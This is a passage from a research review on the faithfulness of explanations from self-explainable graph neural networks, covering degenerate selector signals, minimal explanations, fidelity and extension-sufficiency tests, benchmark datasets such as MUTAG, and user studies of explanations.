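On MNISTsp, SMGNN's explanations had an AUROC of 0.43 against the true digit pixels, slightly worse than random scores, although the model recognised most digits. On RBGV, DIR lost only about two points of accuracy when it kept 1% of each graph instead of the usual 50%. A piece that small cannot show which colour is in the majority, so the selector must have passed on the result in some other way.

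The evidence is weaker in some cases than in others. RBGV was designed to have an anchor set, and the researchers added an isolated comma and full stop to every SST2P graph, but the background pixels and the atoms were already in the data. The single atoms in MUTAG were weakly related to the label, so those explanations were poor but not completely uninformative. The descriptions also come from selected examples, and the settings favoured small explanations more strongly than many users would.

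DIR failed on all four datasets. It highlighted uninformative nodes on RBGV and SST2P, and it barely learned the other two, with accuracies of 20.0% on MNISTsp and 53.5% on MUTAG. GSAT and SMGNN failed on some datasets but not on others. SMGNN highlighted background pixels in one dataset and sensible words in another. GSAT highlighted the digits in MNISTsp but returned the whole graph on SST2P, which explains little. On MUTAG it highlighted single atoms, whereas Miao and colleagues, using a different network and different settings, found that it highlighted NO₂ and NH₂ groups. A user therefore cannot tell from the design alone whether a given model's explanations are meaningful. Someone who controls the training can also deliberately make a model produce degenerate explanations that hide its use of a sensitive attribute, with little or no loss of accuracy.

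Researchers working on text models described this problem in 2019, and Azzolin and colleagues discuss several fixes from that field. One is to train an opposing model to predict the label from whatever the selector leaves out, so that the selector has to include everything useful. DIR has a similar mechanism but still highlighted green and violet nodes. Another fix is to share one encoder between the selector and the classifier. GSAT does this but still highlighted single atoms in MUTAG.

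### Explanations that are too small

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* examines which subgraphs a selector's training loss rewards when the classifier handles fragments correctly. The final version of the paper uses the term "minimal explanation" for the smallest subgraph that receives the same label as the whole graph. It proves that for several common losses, including GSAT's, a perfectly accurate model has the lowest loss exactly when its explanations are minimal.

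The proof assumes that the classifier gives every graph its true label, even if that graph is only a fragment. The RBGV model violates this assumption. A violet node on its own has no blue majority, so its true label is negative, but the classifier labels it positive. This allows the selector to use the node as a signal.

One could try to enforce the assumption by training the classifier on random fragments, each with the label of its original graph. This works badly when the label depends on a count. Removing random nodes from a positive graph with five blue and three red nodes may leave one blue and two red, and the classifier would have to label that fragment positive too. Azzolin and colleagues object to a proposal of this kind because it gives the classifier contradictory training examples.

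Even if the classifier handles fragments correctly, minimal explanations can be uninformative. In RBGV, a subgraph with just one blue node has more blue nodes than red, so it is a minimal explanation for every positive graph. However, it does not show that the rule compares the two counts.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* gives an example with two rules. One labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge, and the other if every node has an edge. When both rules label a graph positive, any single edge is a minimal explanation under either rule, so the explanation can't be used to tell which rule the model follows. A minimal explanation can also highlight a node that isn't the reason for the decision. The second rule labels a graph with three nodes and one edge negative because one node has no edge. But any of the three nodes is a valid minimal explanation, because each has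 no edge when taken alone.

A stricter notion from logic, the prime implicant, avoids this ambiguity. It is a minimal subgraph that keeps the label the same no matter which other parts of the graph one adds back. In a triangle, one edge is a prime implicant for the rule "at least one edge". The rule "every node has an edge" requires two edges, because with only one, adding the third node without its edges would change the label.

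The two notions agree on positive graphs when the rule requires a certain pattern to be present. If a nitro group is enough to make a molecule mutagenic, the molecule stays mutagenic when other atoms are added. A selector then has a sensible target, provided the classifier handles fragments correctly.

But such an explanation can still fail the usual test of necessity. For example, 1,4-dinitrobenzene has two nitro groups, and a minimal explanation contains only one. Removing that group leaves the other, so the label stays the same and the explanation scores zero on necessity and on any harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency. Including every sufficient cause would fix this but could make the explanation very large. For the rule "at least one edge", for instance, the explanation with the highest score is the whole graph. Finding prime implicants or fully faithful explanations is also intractable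 in general, because it involves checking the model on all subgraphs.

### Adding a channel for rules

The same paper proposes a model with two channels. One is an ordinary selector and classifier. The other adds up the feature vectors $x_u$ of all nodes and applies a linear classifier:

$$g_2(G) = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u} x_u\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. A small network combines the outputs of the two channels. The linear channel can represent "more blue than red" with a positive weight for blue and a negative weight for red, and a person can read the rule from those weights. No subgraph is needed. This is also the kind of pooled model whose score splits exactly among the nodes.

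The table shows the accuracy of the version based on GSAT when the researchers switched off one channel after training.

| Label depends on | Both channels | Without the subgraph channel | Without the linear channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether red or blue nodes are more numerous | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| A cycle and at least two red nodes | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Which shape the graph contains | 93 | 34 | 93 |

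The model used the appropriate channel or channels in all three tasks. On real datasets, its accuracy was close to that of the models without the linear channel. Its F1 score (another measure of accuracy) was 99 instead of 97 on AIDS, a set of molecules, and its AUROC was 65 instead of 66 on BBBP. The results were mixed on graphs unlike the training data. The SMGNN version's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% on one set of larger or differently built red-blue graphs, but fell from 62% to 43% on one of the tests with shapes.

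The linear channel removes one reason for a selector to use signals, since the model no longer has to express a majority as a subgraph. Signals are still possible, because the subgraph channel's selector still receives the whole graph and a linear function of summed features can represent only simple rules. On the AIDS dataset, different training runs of one version relied on different channels without losing accuracy, so the model may also use a subgraph where a simple rule would be enough.

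### Explanations that include too much

Weak limits on the size of an explanation cause the opposite problem. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied why models that differ only in their random seed often give different explanations. They attribute this to redundancy, since a weak limit lets the selector include unnecessary edges, which vary between runs. To address this, they combine the explanations of several independently trained models and treat edges on which the explanations differ as unreliable. An ensemble might also expose some degenerate explanations, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same color, green or violet, for "positive".

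In practice, it is easy to make the limit too weak. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to choosing settings by validation accuracy, which gives no reason to exclude harmless extra edges. But when Tai, Liu and colleagues strengthened the limit by increasing SMGNN's size penalty on BA-2Motifs, accuracy fell from at least 95% to about 93% and then to 81%, and even the scores of edges in the true pattern became unstable.

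*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, by Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), proposes a different remedy. If an explanation contains what the model needs, the selector should pick the same subgraph again when it receives only the explanation. After ordinary training, the method freezes the encoder and continues to train the selector and the classifier with an extra loss:

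$$L_{\text{SC}} = \big|\, G_S^{(1)} - G_S^{(2)} \big|$$

Here $G_S^{(1)}$ holds the edge scores for the original graph, and $G_S^{(2)}$ holds those for the explanation. Tai and colleagues found that the two sets of scores differ mainly on edges outside the known correct pattern, and that the extra training improves explanations across several measures and benchmarks.

They argue that faithfulness implies self-consistency, as their project page writes it:

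$$f(G_S) = f(G) \ \Longrightarrow\ e(G) = e(G_S)$$

Even if this holds, the reverse does not. In RBGV, the selector picks the green node in a negative graph. If it then receives only that node, the red and blue counts are both zero, so red is at least equal to blue and the selector picks green again. The explanation is self-consistent but uninformative. If the selector always returns the only node in a single-node graph, the violet explanation is also self-consistent. Self-consistency training can therefore remove unstable edges while leaving a stable but uninformative signal in place.

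Tai, Liu and colleagues explain the instability by message passing. Reducing the weight of some edges changes the vectors of the nearby nodes, which changes the scores of other edges. Their repair, called self-denoising, needs no further training. It runs the selector twice and lowers the score $m^{(1)}$ of each edge in proportion to the change between the runs:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

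Suppose one edge scores 0.80 and then 0.75, while another scores 0.85 and then 0.35. With $\eta = 1$, their new scores are 0.76 and 0.43, so the stable edge now ranks higher. In tests with four self-explainable models on four datasets, agreement with the known correct patterns improved in all 16 cases. The largest gain in AUROC was from 0.835 to 0.874. The method added about 4–6% to the computation, compared with about 400% for an ensemble of five models.

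The faithfulness results were mixed. For one model on Mutagenicity, Fidelity− worsened from 0.37% to 1.22% while the AUROC improved. A stable degenerate signal would also keep its high score. These repairs address noise in an explanation that already contains the right evidence, but they cannot supply evidence it leaves out.

### Are models built on parts exposed?

Models that compare a graph with prototypes have sometimes given unfaithful explanations. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested two such models, ProtGNN and PIGNN, and a selector-based model, GISST. They trained each model five times on each of four datasets and compared its explanations with random subgraphs of the same size.

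One version of PIGNN classified every graph in BA-2Motifs correctly, but its explanations did worse than random subgraphs. Keeping only the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct in 59% of cases, compared with 50% for a random subgraph. Removing the explanation did so in only 1% of cases, compared with 50%, so the highlighted parts were neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction. On BBBP, the same version's explanations did better than random subgraphs on both measures. Keeping only the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct in 7% of cases, compared with 20% for a random subgraph, and removing it did so in 33%, compared with 22%.

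Christiansen and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be faithful to the prototypes but become inaccurate when the model translates it into nodes and edges. This problem differs from that of a selector that signals the label, but it would similarly mislead a user who sees only the highlighted subgraph.

The way a model computes its explicit parts determines whether it could also use hidden signals. The rest of this argument is inferred from the models' formulas, not from experiments.

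A fixed pattern test, as in GDLNN, cannot encode the label in this way. The test for "contains a violet node" gives 1 for every RBGV graph, positive or negative. The model cannot change that result to encode its decision, so it needs patterns whose results differ between graphs to distinguish the classes.

A fixed test is not enough if the importance of each pattern depends on a pooled vector, as it does in ProgNet. Suppose one of ProgNet's patterns is a violet node, and the model multiplies its contribution by a number computed from the whole graph. If that number is the difference between the blue and red counts, the violet node contributes positively in positive graphs and negatively in negative ones. The contributions would add up exactly to the score, but the explanation would attribute the entire decision to the violet node, even though it occurs in every graph.

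SLIM's landmarks are less exposed to this signal. Each part's description depends only on nodes up to three edges away, so an isolated violet node has the same description, and the same landmark weights, in every graph. A landmark could more easily encode the label in molecules, because they are small. In 4-nitroaniline, eight of the ten parts include the nitro group's nitrogen. Since SLIM learns its landmarks together with the classifier, it could assign all eight to a landmark that means "near something mutagenic". A chemist looking up that landmark would find carbons, oxygens and a nitrogen with little in common except the label they support.

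Learned clusters can even encode the label in their numbering, because the network that assigns nodes to clusters can use several rounds of message passing. For example, it could put one half of a molecule in cluster 1 and the other half in cluster 2 if the molecule is mutagenic, and swap the numbers if it is not. A classifier that receives the clusters in numbered order could then predict the label from the order. Losses that reward compact, balanced clusters would not prevent this, because renumbering the clusters does not change those losses. GIP is protected against this signal because its similarity score ignores the numbering, but its cluster vectors can still carry information from elsewhere in the graph.

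Such leakage could explain why a decision tree needed the importance scores of the Subgraph Concept Network's clusters to predict the label on House-Colour. But the scores may instead have recorded the colour of the house, which the description of the clusters had lost.

Concept bottleneck models first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to predict the label. Azzolin and colleagues describe research showing a related problem in which these models learn unintended meanings for their concepts but still predict the label correctly. The only fully reliable remedy the paper reports is to have people label the concepts in detail. Learned landmarks and clusters have no agreed meanings to label, so this remedy would require choosing the parts in advance.

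A less demanding precaution would be to learn the parts without the labels and freeze them before training the classifier. The assignments then could not be trained to encode the label. Mesquita and colleagues found that fixed random clusters were about as accurate as learned ones, so freezing the assignments might reduce accuracy only slightly. The vectors within each part would also need to be fixed or limited to local information, since they could otherwise encode the label.

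## How can an explanation's faithfulness be tested?

Fidelity, the usual test of faithfulness, is measured by deleting either the explanation or the rest of the graph and checking how the output changes. But besides removing evidence, deletion may produce a graph unlike any in the training data, and that alone may change the output.

### Why deletion misleads

Suppose every molecule in a training set has ten atoms, and two classifiers label a molecule mutagenic when its score is above zero:

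$$A = 2\,(\text{nitro groups}) + 0.4\,(\text{atoms}) - 5, \qquad B = 2\,(\text{nitro groups}) - 1$$

For any molecule with ten atoms, the two scores are identical. For fragments, they are not:

| Graph | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-nitroaniline | 1 | 1 |
| Nitro group alone | −1.8 | 1 |
| 4-nitroaniline without the nitro group | −2.2 | −1 |
| 4-nitroaniline without three ring carbons | −0.2 | 1 |

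Among molecules with ten atoms, the nitro group determines the label in both models. Yet in model A, the nitro group would be insufficient according to Fidelity−, and three arbitrarily chosen carbons would be necessary according to Fidelity+. Nothing in the training data would have taught model A to handle molecules with three or seven atoms sensibly.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, object that the standard measures test a classifier on fragments unlike the molecules it learned from. A nitro group, for example, has only two edges, so it is far smaller than those molecules. Removing atoms or bonds may also break the rules of valency and produce impossible molecules, as *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives an example in which a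 model's vectors for explanations cut out of a toxic molecule were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. A low score could then mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the model cannot handle the fragment.

### Removing a few edges at random

Zheng and colleagues propose smaller deletions. Let $R$ be the explanation, $f$ the probability of the label, and $E_\alpha(H)$ a random sample that includes each edge of $H$ with probability $\alpha$. Robust fidelity averages over many samples:

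$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(R \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus R))\big]$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary measures. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9, so one test removes about a tenth of the edges inside the explanation and the other removes about a tenth of those outside it.

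The measures were tested by damaging the known correct pattern in each graph, removing some of its edges and adding others, and then checking whether each measure ranked the results by their distance from the correct pattern. With a perfect ranking, the correlation between score and distance is −1 for Fidelity+ and 1 for Fidelity−. GCN stands for graph convolutional network, a common message-passing model.

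| Model and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The robust measures ranked the explanations perfectly in all four cases. But on Tree-Grid, a dataset for classifying single nodes, both the ordinary and the robust measures ranked GIN's explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this dataset.

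The experiment assumes that the models rely on the known pattern, so it checks a measure of faithfulness against a standard of plausibility. Small deletions also make the test weak for small explanations. If each of a nitro group's two edges has a 10% chance of removal, 81% of samples leave the group intact. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation consisting of the whole graph still gets a perfect Fidelity−.

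### Replacing messages with noise

Many explanation methods weaken an edge instead of deleting it, by multiplying the message it carries by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *NICE* that this removes information but also shrinks the message, and that the shrinkage accumulates over the rounds of message passing. Even when they kept exactly the known correct pattern and masked the rest, the graph's vector shifted noticeably, so poor explanations cannot be the only cause of the shift.

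Their alternative mixes each message $m$ with noise $\epsilon$, a vector of the same length that points in a random direction:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

For example, the message (3, 4) has a squared length of 25. If $\rho = 0.36$, masking turns it into (1.08, 1.44), with a squared length of 3.24. With noise, the average squared length is still 25, with 9 from the original message and 16 from the noise.

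Luo and colleagues compared the two techniques on two molecular tasks about rings. They kept either the correct edges or an equal share of edges chosen at random. The table shows the loss of support for the original label, where 0 means no loss.

| Task | Edges kept | Loss with masking | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | Correct | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count | Random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
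| Rings-Max | Correct | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max | Random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Noise disturbs the model much less, but that alone does not make it a better test of faithfulness. Such a test has to distinguish correct edges from random ones, and with noise the two scored about the same. This may be because the noise affects only messages along edges, so each node's own vector still reaches the classifier.

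NICE uses noise to produce explanations, not to evaluate them. It starts with fully corrupted messages and learns how far to restore each one so as to recover the original label with as little restoration as possible. It then scores each edge by its contribution to the recovery. Its explanations had the highest plausibility, measured by AUROC, on all eight datasets. On Mutagenicity, its AUROC for the expected chemical groups was 0.871, compared with 0.856 for the next best method.

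### Testing the measures on explanations known to be unfaithful

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether faithfulness measures detect explanations that are certainly unfaithful. To produce such explanations, they added a loss that trained self-explainable models to highlight nodes unrelated to the task. These were green and violet nodes on RBGV, corner pixels on MNISTsp, a comma or full stop on SST2P, and, on MUTAG, hydrogen atoms for one label and carbon atoms for the other. With this loss, GSAT's accuracy on MUTAG fell by only one percentage point, to 79.6%.

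A measure of sufficiency, such as Fidelity−, changes the rest of the graph and rejects the explanation if at least one change alters the predicted label or leaves the model nearly undecided. A measure of necessity, such as Fidelity+, changes the explanation itself and rejects it if the predicted label stays the same. Measures that sample random changes could try up to 50 per graph. The table shows the percentage of GSAT's unfaithful explanations that each measure rejected, so higher is better. A dash means the explanations had no edges to remove.

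| Measure | Change to the graph | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | Delete the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Fidelity− | Delete everything else | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Robust Fidelity+ | Delete some edges of the explanation | – | 61 | 61 | – |
| Robust Fidelity− | Delete some of the other edges | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Suf | Swap everything else with another graph's | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
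| EST | Delete some of the other nodes and edges | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

On MUTAG, Fidelity+ accepted 95% of the unfaithful explanations. Deleting the nodes that signal the label disrupts the prediction, which makes those nodes look necessary. Robust Fidelity− does badly on RBGV because it removes only edges, but the label depends on the number of red and blue nodes.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

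The last measure in the table, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), is Azzolin and colleagues' own proposal. It considers every graph $G'$ that contains the explanation $R$ and is itself part of the original graph $G$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole model, including the selector, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. A high value means that changing something outside the explanation can change the prediction. For example, the model might give a negative label to an RBGV graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, and highlight the green node as the explanation. Deleting two red nodes would leave a blue majority and change the label, so EST would reject the explanation. If the explanation were the three red nodes instead, no deletion outside it could create a blue majority, so EST would accept it.

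There are too many such graphs to try them all, so EST samples them by keeping each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then doing the same for the edges. This sampling helps explain why EST missed about half of the unfaithful explanations on RBGV, since a random half of a graph with 80 red nodes and 20 blue ones will almost never have a blue majority. With more samples, EST's rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the other measures stayed at about 17% or did not improve.

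EST has an advantage over Fidelity+ and Fidelity− in this benchmark because it tries 50 deletions per graph, while each of them makes only one. But Robust Fidelity− also tries 50, and it still rejected fewer explanations than EST on all four datasets. EST also reports the worst case, whereas robust fidelity normally reports an average. If one deletion in 50 reverses a confident prediction, the average hardly changes, but EST reports the full change.

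Azzolin and colleagues then applied EST to the models they had trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Model | EST (% rejected) | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV | DIR | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
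| MUTAG | SMGNN | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The rejection rates mostly agree with what the explanations highlighted. On MNISTsp, EST rejected nearly all of SMGNN's explanations, which consisted of background pixels, and very few of GSAT's, which showed the digit.

Some of the rejections may be false alarms, because EST also deletes parts of the graph and so can create inputs unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk, arguing that it is worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one. To measure it, they trained models to highlight everything relevant, such as all the red nodes in a negative RBGV graph. EST wrongly rejected 1% of these explanations on RBGV and 1–7% on MNISTsp. Suf rejected 76–93% and 35–86% respectively, so its 99% rejection rate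 on MUTAG is weak evidence that it can detect misleading explanations. The check did not include molecules, which are probably more sensitive to missing atoms than images are to missing patches. EST's false alarm rate may therefore be higher than 1–7% on MUTAG, where it rejected 64.5% of GSAT's explanations.

EST cannot detect irrelevant material in an explanation. Adding nodes leaves fewer graphs to try, so the maximum can only fall or stay the same. GSAT scored a perfect 0% on SST2P because it returned the whole graph. Comparisons of models by EST should therefore use explanations of the same size.

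### Planted patterns

Tai and colleagues also note that fidelity can favour redundant explanations, and they judge explanations mainly by how well they match known correct patterns. This avoids deletion, but it works only if the model used the pattern the researchers had in mind.

Even in simple synthetic data, a model may not use the whole motif that distinguishes the classes. BA-2Motifs has 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each, and *Ising on the Graph* (2024) describes the task as telling whether a random graph has a house shape or a cycle attached. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so a model can distinguish the classes by that edge alone. *QGShap* (2025) therefore tests whether an explanation finds this edge. An explanation that showed only the extra edge could be perfectly faithful and still score poorly when compared with the full house. For a graph with a cycle, the model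 might choose the label because the edge is missing, which no explanation subgraph can show.

An explanation can also match the expected pattern but leave out other features the model uses. Azzolin and colleagues coloured two corner pixels of each MNISTsp image to match its label, and trained models to highlight only the digit. The models were at least 99.9% accurate on validation data, and their explanations looked right. When they swapped the colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Of the tests for faithfulness, Robust Fidelity− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and EST rejected about half.

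### Random graphs with known differences

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, used classes whose differences are known from theory. In one task, models had to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs, whose edges are placed at random, from Barabási–Albert graphs, in which each new node attaches preferentially to well-connected ones. The two classes differ mainly in the distribution of degree, the number of neighbours a node has. Each node had four features: its degree, its neighbours' average degree, how densely its neighbours are connected to each other, and its core number, which indicates how deep it lies in a densely connected region.

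All the models reached 100% accuracy, but GNNExplainer's importance scores for the features varied with model type, number of layers, vector size and random seed. In the graph convolutional networks, degree usually did not get the highest score. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that GNNExplainer is unreliable for general insights into how these models decide.

The individual explanations may still have been faithful, because changing the seed produced a new model, which may have learned a different rule. For example, a model could ignore degree and use core numbers instead. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three edges, nearly every node has a core number of three, whereas core numbers vary in Erdős–Rényi graphs. Explaining one fixed model several times would separate instability in the explanation method from differences between models.

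### Nitro groups and the two datasets called MUTAG

The name MUTAG refers to two different datasets, which affects what counts as a correct explanation. *RelEx* (2020) describes the original as 188 aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds. If every molecule contains a nitro group, its presence cannot separate the two classes, although the number of nitro groups or their surroundings might. A highlighted nitro group is therefore weak evidence of how a model distinguished these molecules. The same limitation applies to GraphOracle, whose top fragment for mutagenic molecules in MUTAG contained a nitro group.

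The caution does not apply to the larger set of 4,337 molecules, often called Mutagenicity. Azzolin and colleagues call this set MUTAG, and *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) calls it Mutag. Some of its molecules have no nitro group, so a model can use the group's presence. Researchers still disagree about which groups count as correct explanations. The 2022 paper argues that NH₂ has very little influence in this dataset, because enzymes must activate it before it becomes fully mutagenic, and the tests behind the data did not include them. But Ying and colleagues counted NH₂ as correct when they evaluated GNNExplainer, as did Miao and colleagues for GSAT.

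Benchmarks can avoid conflicts between the labels and the expected groups by discarding molecules, as in the reduced set of 1,768 that Muschalik and colleagues used. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* describes this selection, which makes the expected answer more consistent but leaves out about 59% of the data, including the molecules where the simple rule fails. *Ising on the Graph* found that, even for the remaining molecules, the explanations treated as correct are occasionally incomplete.

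Nitro groups do not always make a molecule mutagenic. In *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, five of nine nitrobenzenes were not mutagenic. *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models* examines one such molecule, 1-ethyl-2-nitrobenzene, with models that are not graph networks. The rest of the molecule deactivates the nitro group, which several of the models captured and another did not. The nitro group therefore played different roles in different models of the same molecule. If we know what causes a label, we know only what a model could have learned. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore compares explanations only with the model's own behaviour and leaves domain knowledge to a separate evaluation.

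### What would a fair comparison look like?

To test whether explicit parts and connections make explanations more faithful, researchers would need to compare a pooled model with an equally accurate part-based model. The explanations should be the same size and come from the same method, which was not the case when GDLNN was compared with SubgraphX. The measure used for the comparison should also differ from what either model is trained to optimise. GIP does not meet this condition, because it is trained on a similarity score much like the one used to evaluate it.

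The data should also require the model to use connections. One could adapt the two paths from the SLIM example by joining two small grids (A) and two houses (B) in the order A-A-B-B for one label and A-B-A-B for the other, so that the model cannot determine the label by counting parts.

This design would also avoid the problem with deletion. Removing the A–A and B–B edges and joining each freed grid to a house turns the first arrangement into the second. If each shape uses a single node for all its joining edges, every node keeps the same number of neighbours. The rewired graph is an ordinary member of the other class, so a change in the model's output cannot be due to an unfamiliar graph. A faithful explanation should give a high rank to the edges whose rewiring changes the output.

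Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov's second task has some of these properties. They rewired four real networks, including the internet and a network of US airports, by different amounts. Their "1k" graphs keep every node's degree, and their "2k" graphs also keep the number of edges between nodes of each pair of degrees. If we treat nodes of the same degree as one type of part, the two classes have the same parts but different connections. However, one input feature was the average degree of a node's neighbours, which gives the model information about connections before any message passing. A fair test would leave this feature out. The study also compared only pooled models.

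*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* comes close to the rest of the design by applying the same explanation methods to GIN (a pooled model) and to models with learned prototypes or small learned graphs. The table shows the results on BA-2Motifs, where all four models were at least 99% accurate. Each score is the number of nodes in both the explanation and the planted pattern, divided by the number in at least one of them. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

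| Model | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN (pooled) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| ProtGNN (prototypes) | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| KerGNN (small learned graphs) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| XGKN (small learned graphs) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The explicit patterns gave no clear advantage with any of the three methods. XGKN, the paper's own model, scored 0.50 with an explanation method designed for such models, equal to GIN's best result. The choice of method can therefore reverse the ranking. Altering the learned patterns in the earlier part-based models often had little effect on the explanations of individual graphs, which suggests that the models may not use those patterns as intended.

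These scores measure agreement with a planted pattern, and the researchers chose the cut-off for each explanation to maximise that agreement. The paper also reports sufficiency and necessity, using random subgraphs to reduce the problem with deletion. ProtGNN did better on both than the models with small learned graphs. But none of the datasets has labels that depend only on how the parts are connected, and none of the models has an explicit table of connections like SLIM's. The study is therefore evidence about explicit patterns, but it does not test the value of explicit connections.

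## Do people make better use of explanations by parts and connections?

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with a model, but whether a decision is easier to explain also depends on whether people can use the explanation. A table of connections could describe a classifier perfectly and still leave a chemist unable to predict how the classifier will label the next molecule. To test this, researchers have to give people explanations and measure what they can do with them.

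### What researchers ask people to do

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) pairs forward simulation with counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they are also given the output and have to work out what would change it. For example, they might be asked whether 4-nitroaniline would keep its label if the nitro group were elsewhere on the ring. Other studies measure whether people notice the model's errors or make better decisions with its help.

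An explanation can help people with one task but not another. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 participants guessed how a text classifier would label reviews, and edited the reviews to lower its confidence. None of the explanations helped them guess the labels, but the word weights of a simple linear classifier and general explanations of a larger language model did help them with the editing.

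Prior knowledge can also distort the results. A chemist who knows that nitro groups can cause mutations can often predict an accurate classifier's label without any explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), which tested explanations of image classifiers, guards against this by designing the task so that guessing the true label scores only 50%. It also includes a group that gets no explanation and a group that gets an uninformative one.

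### Studies with explanations of graphs

Most studies with graphs ask people which explanation they prefer. Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, surveyed 15 medicinal chemists at Bayer. Each of the 24 questions showed a molecule with four maps of the atoms responsible for its solubility, melting point or tendency to dissolve in fat. The chemists could choose the most convincing map or reject them all.

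One map came from class activation mapping on an ordinary pooled model. The chemists did not choose it significantly more often than chance, and its result did not differ significantly from that of a map of one randomly chosen entry of the atoms' vectors. They clearly preferred two maps from a model trained with extra penalties that make the entries of the atoms' vectors more independent and the output layer rely on fewer of them. The penalties reduced predictive performance on all ten properties the model was trained on, though only slightly for some.

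Henderson and colleagues asked survey participants which atoms drive a property, not which atoms the model relied on, so the survey measured plausibility. It could not measure whether people could detect errors, because molecules with grossly inaccurate predictions had been excluded. The user study in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* has the same limitation, because its participants saw a film review and its sentiment, then picked the graph of words that best explained the sentiment.

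Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GnnXemplar*, compared text explanations with subgraphs. Their method explains a model that labels single nodes. It picks typical nodes of each class, and a language model writes a rule describing what each one shares with similar nodes. In the user study, 60 participants saw five explanations in both forms and chose the form they preferred for each. They chose the text in 200 of 300 cases. For one question, the researchers had deliberately picked a small, simple subgraph, and the preference narrowed to 36 participants for the text and 24 for the subgraph. A chemical group is also a small subgraph, so the preference for text may not carry over to molecules.

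*Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) gives some reasons why subgraphs are hard to read. The same subgraph can look different depending on its layout, and following many nodes and edges is tiring. Chemists have conventions for drawing molecules, which should help with the first problem.

Two other studies of verbal explanations also relied on people's ratings. *GraphXAIN* (2024) asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to rate explanations for qualities such as understandability, trust and convincingness. In *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), the researchers themselves scored their method against GNNExplainer on ten node-classification tasks, without knowing which method produced each explanation.

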